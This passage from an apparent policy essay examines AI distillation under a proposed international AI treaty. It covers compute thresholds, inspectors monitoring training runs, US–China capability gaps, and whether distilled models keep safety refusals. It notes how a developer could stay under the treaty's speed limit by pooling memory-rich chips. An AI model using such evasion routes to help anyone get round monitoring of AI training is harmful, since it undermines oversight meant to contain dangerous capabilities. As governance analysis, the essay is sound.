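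The rules for monitored runs might be more useful to a joint project than the thresholds. A developer would have to submit all its training code and data before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the methods the draft covers include data generation. The articles on definitions, training limits and restricted research don't mention distillation, but a joint project could add it. Inspectors could then use the stored fingerprints to search the submitted data for answers from the project's models.

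The draft would also require any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s could do the arithmetic for fine-tuning V3 on 32 billion tokens in about 16 days, but their combined 1.28 terabytes of memory couldn't hold V3's 671 billion parameters at two bytes each. A distiller would have to compress the weights or choose a smaller model.

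The draft treaty limits a cluster's arithmetic speed but not its memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters, but consider it less important overall. For fine-tuning a very large model, memory can matter more than speed. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of an H100's speed, so a developer could connect more than 100 of them, with about ten terabytes of memory in total, without exceeding the limit. A treaty meant to catch distillation should limit memory as well as speed.

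### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. MIRI cites an estimate that the number needed falls about threefold each year, and says more recent data suggest a much faster decline. At the slower rate, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today, which is more than the estimate for K3's pre-training.

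Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with considerably fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, made the same point on X and said that some of these models had advanced the frontier. A country could therefore train the equivalent of most of 2026's Claude models with less than a tenth of the compute that Forethought's limit allows.

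In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties based on monitoring chips, because smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, is less alarmed. He points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more compute. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would bring this down to 10^26, which is still a large run. Anthropic hasn't published the figure for Fable 5, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

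Companies have also discussed limits based on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A loss limit would stay effective longer as methods improve, because a more efficient run would reach it sooner. But Kaplan stresses that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers also comes later, so a limit on loss alone would miss distillation.

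Members could instead keep lowering a compute threshold. To offset a threefold improvement each year, they would have to lower the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. The monitoring threshold would fall from 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s at full speed, to about two hours' work for the same chips. Many ordinary companies would then need foreign inspectors' approval to adapt a model to their own documents. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by restricting research into better training methods, so that the thresholds need not fall. That would slow the development of new base models, but a distiller could still improve an old base model with better answers.

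## How far behind the outsider stays, and whether the leak does harm

An outside developer with a good base model can train a capable student on a few million of the teacher's answers. The argument's fourth premise is that the student comes close enough to the teacher, and soon enough, to matter. A project can't prevent all copying, but it has some control over how long a copy takes to appear.

### The shortest possible lag

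Suppose the project releases each model *d* months after finishing it, and an outsider then needs *s* months to collect answers and train on them. The outsider will trail the project by at least *d* + *s* months on any skill it can get only from the project's models. If the project waits six months and the outsider needs three, the lag is at least nine months. It will often be longer because there are gaps between models. If the project finishes a new one every four months, the outsider's newest copied skills will be between nine and thirteen months old.

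During a six-month delay, the members' hospitals and ministries also do without the best model, though the project could still send them finished results. The delay doesn't extend the members' lead over the outsider, because they get the model three months before the outsider has its copy whether the project waits six months or none. Only the project's own staff gain from waiting, so a delay suits a project that wants time for safety work much better than one that wants a commercial lead for its members.

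The delay depends on when the model is first released to anyone who might distil it. If founding members get the model after one month and the public gets it after six, a distiller sheltered by a founding member trails by only four months.

Part of a long delay can also be wasted. If the outsider's own research would reach the same skill *h* months after the project, it never trails by more than *h*, and any delay beyond *h* − *s* is a loss to the members with no benefit to the project. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. If *h* is seven and *s* is three, the project should wait no more than four months. But distillation may have helped the Chinese developers during that period, so their unaided lag may have been longer.

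Three months for *s* is a guess. Alibaba's alleged campaign in the spring lasted 45 days, and fine-tuning takes hours or days on a large cluster. A well-prepared developer might need only six weeks for a simple skill, but much longer for one that also takes a lot of reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an early version of its strongest line of models, gives a real example of *d*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees had the model from 24 February 2026 and selected partners had it from 7 April. On 9 June, the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If the February version was the same model, the delay was about six weeks for partners and three and a half months for everybody else.

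### What happens when the project pauses

As long as the project keeps improving its models, an outsider that copies them stays roughly the same distance behind. Copying matters most for a slow outsider. One that did research at half the project's speed would fall another six months behind every year on its own, but copying keeps it nine months behind.

Suppose the project stops both development and model releases because its newest model looks dangerous. The outsider is then nine months behind. Over the next three months (*s*) it finishes copying the last released model, which leaves it six months (*d*) behind. After that it has nothing left to copy and can close the gap only through its own research. If that research runs at a fraction *f* of the project's former speed, the outsider catches up about *s* + *d*/*f* months after the project stops.

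The project might instead keep releasing models it had already finished, since the members have paid for them. The outsider can then reach the project's level in *d* + *s* months by copying these models, however weak its own research is.

| Outsider's research speed, as a share of the project's | Draws level if releases stop too | Draws level if releases continue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 months | 9 months |
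| Half | 15 months | 9 months |
| A quarter | 27 months | 9 months |

A three-month pause shortens the project's lead by three months in every case. Stopping releases helps only if the pause is longer and the outsider is slower than the project. Once the outsider has caught up with the project, it can move ahead only through its own research.

These figures probably overstate the project's lead a little. The outsider would do some research while it was copying, and the student model might speed up that research. The figures also depend on the project keeping its unreleased work secret, and theft or a departing researcher could expose that work.

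Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to go slowly at crucial points. That would help if the lead came from something outsiders can't copy. But if progress becomes much faster, as Forethought thinks it may, a nine-month lag will leave an outsider who distills the project's models much further behind in ability, at least until the project pauses.

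### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

The best available measure of the gap is the Epoch AI index that SCSP reproduces, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chooses the values that best predict the observed scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits all the scores when new results arrive, so figures from different months don't match exactly.

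In SCSP's comparison, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap amounts to a little over four months. The conversion is rough. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. At that rate, five points would be only two and a half months.

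scaling01 made an early estimate of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval from about 154 to 158, and put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. That is a backward-looking gap, meaning the time since American models were as good as K3 is now. A forward-looking gap is the time until Chinese models match today's best American one, and a project planning a pause needs that figure more. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at 161 and projected that Moonshot and Z.AI would reach that level in late December 2026, with the overall Chinese trend getting there in March 2027. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff first had the model, the lag would be ten to twelve months. SCSP's higher score for K3 would bring the dates forward.

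Other measures give very different answers. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to agents and short programming tasks, scaling01 put K3 less than two months behind. Fedasiuk went further in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes the remaining gap as a couple of weeks. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, in early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

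Benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. Public scores also leave out models that American companies have finished but not released.

The newest figures suggest that the gap has widened again. In July, RANE (2026) described K3 as only slightly behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. By early December, its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that those two models led Epoch's index in November.

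### Why a shrinking gap doesn't identify its cause

Distillation would narrow the gap, but so would several other things. scaling01 points out that following is easier than leading, because the leader's results show which directions work. Popular benchmarks are also easy targets for reinforcement learning. Comparing America with only the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories makes the gap look smaller, because those are the laboratories whose bets succeeded. K3's size matters too, since it has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4.

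scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a moment when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. But on Epoch's index the gap grew during most of 2025, so a different choice of index would support a different story, and scaling01 doesn't consider the estimate a good one either.

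The pattern across skills is more suggestive. K3 is strongest in coding, where Moonshot allegedly collected Claude's outputs in bulk, and weak in hacking, which Anthropic's filters restrict. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would training hardest on work that customers pay for and computers can check.

Changes in access might provide better evidence. Anthropic tightened its defences in the second half of 2026, and K3.1 Pro then fell further behind than K3 had been. But American companies also released several new models that autumn, which would have widened the gap anyway. Short of a controlled comparison, it would be more convincing if Chinese models fell further behind in the restricted skills but not in others.

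### What a gap costs a project that wants control

A leak shortens the lead of a project that wants to prevent a race. It also puts the project under more pressure to build dangerous military applications, a pressure Forethought expects a larger lead to reduce. The members may agree to a six-month pause if they think a rival is nine months behind, but they probably won't if they think it is only three months behind.

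Stopping distillation alone wouldn't create that lead. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped its index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The companies that overtook these models mostly had the resources to do so through their own research. A joint project would first have to include those companies or stop them from training rival models, as Forethought's treaty would. Distillation would become the main threat to the lead only after that.

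To contain a dangerous ability, a project needs outsiders to stay behind long enough for defenders to prepare. If its model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders with early access can repair them before outsiders have a similar model. Four months may be enough to fix a web browser, whose users get updates automatically, but hospital equipment can take years to replace. Some biological threats may have no defence, in which case a longer gap would only postpone the danger.

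Publishing the student's weights makes each of these problems worse. K3 has been free to download since July, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with enough computers to run a published student, including criminals and states that the project has cut off, is only as far behind the project as the student is. Publication also weakens Forethought's bargain with countries in good standing, because restricted access to the project's model is a smaller reward when a free model is only a few months behind.

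Military use is a further harm for some members. Just Security cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But the Chinese military would probably have bought DeepSeek's models without any distillation, so the leak is responsible only for however much distillation improved them. An equally good model also wouldn't give China's military equal power, because China has less computing capacity to run copies of it. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%.

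### Do safeguards survive distillation?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Just Security writes that research suggests distillation can erode safety training, but neither source reports a test of this. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) relays a warning that some powerful new models may have fewer guardrails than American ones, which isn't a test of distillation either.

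Some of a provider's safeguards run outside the model, including request filters, account checks and bans for misuse. Distillation does not copy these, because a student model learns from the original model's answers and these safeguards leave no trace in them. The outside developer has to build its own or go without.

Refusals are different because they are text, so a student that trains on a teacher's refusals can learn to refuse, just as the students of Yang and colleagues learned to ask follow-up questions. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that students trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text than their base models. But those students imitated general conversation. A distiller collecting solutions to programming problems sees few refusals and will normally discard the ones it gets, because they don't solve the problem.

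Whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests therefore depends mostly on its developer. A developer that cares about safety can add refusals afterwards at modest cost. One that doesn't care would have released an unsafe model even without distillation, but that model would have been less capable. The leak therefore adds harm more by giving the model dangerous skills than by leaving out safeguards.

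A good test would take two copies of a base model, train one on a strong teacher's coding transcripts, and give both the same safety training. It would then measure how often each copy refuses harmful requests and how well it carries out the ones it accepts. If the taught copy refused just as often but was much better at hacking, Anthropic would be right about the danger but wrong about its cause, which would be the copy's greater skill.

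K3's poor hacking score suggests that the most dangerous skills had not spread to it by July, whatever safeguards it had. This is only modestly reassuring, because a gap of a few months soon closes. According to scaling01, none of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published for K3 covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, so outsiders have to test those areas themselves.

### The case for letting capability spread

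People who want AI's benefits to reach more countries can see the same leak as a good thing. They argue that the project's owners, which in Forethought's plan are mainly nine rich countries, gain power over any outside country that relies on the restricted service to run its hospitals and schools.

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make the general argument without discussing distillation. They warn that "sharing" can reproduce dependency, and that poorer countries want control over AI as well as its products. These countries have reason to doubt promises of shared benefits. Governments agreed that poor countries would benefit when researchers used their genetic resources, but those countries have usually failed to get the resulting medicines in exchange. The United Nations declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but most nations still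 have little part in it. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its large market to demand both frontier models and the means to build its own.

On this view, distillation supplies what the powerful countries would never agree to share. A government can run a published student model on its own computers, adapt it to local languages and keep its citizens' data at home. A hospital using a downloaded model would have been unaffected when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026.

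Distillation can also lower prices. If customers can cheaply get the level of ability the project offered nine months ago, they will pay the project extra only for the improvement since then, which limits what it can charge even as a monopoly. RANE reports that K3 costs materially less per task than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* found Chinese open models drastically cheaper to use. Neither report attributes the low prices to distillation. Efficient design and competition between the companies that run open models could also explain them.

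A capable model outside the project would be a check on the project's power that its members couldn't vote to remove. This argument is harder to dismiss, because Forethought itself lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralising AI, and the protections it proposes all depend on the members keeping to the treaty.

However, distillation helps excluded countries only indirectly. Most of the developers best placed to do it are in China. Other countries benefit if those developers publish the weights, but the developers can stop publishing at any time. A published student model also reflects its developer's choices, which in DeepSeek's case may include training to steer conversations away from dissidents. A country that runs a student model controls the version it has but still depends on someone else for the next one. If the project stopped releasing models, the students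 would soon stop improving except through their developers' own research.

### The facts on which the two sides part

The case for strict controls and the case for tolerating distillation both depend on distillation making a large difference. If Moonshot would have built nearly the same model without Claude's answers, the leak did little to shrink the United States' lead or to improve the model available to Kenya, which would weaken both cases equally.

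They also differ over what a project would do with a longer lead. A leak that cut the lead from nine months to four would do serious harm if the project would have used that time to test its models and pause when they looked dangerous. If it would have built the next model as fast as it could, the lost months would matter mainly to its investors. A treaty could make testing and pausing more likely by fixing in advance which test results trigger a pause, but no joint project has yet had to keep such a promise.

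People also disagree about how dangerous the copied skills are. A student model that can write good accounting software nine months after the project's model could do so hurts only the project's sales. But one that helps an amateur make a virus is a disaster even if it arrives two years late, and cheaper tutoring in other countries wouldn't make up for it. Most skills lie between these cases, and hacking is the hardest to judge because the same model also helps defenders.

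Finally, they disagree about whether several developers racing is a greater threat than one project with nobody to restrain it. Evidence can help with parts of this, such as whether a close rival makes developers shorten their safety tests. But people will still see a strong outside model as a danger if they trust the nine founders and as protection if they fear them.
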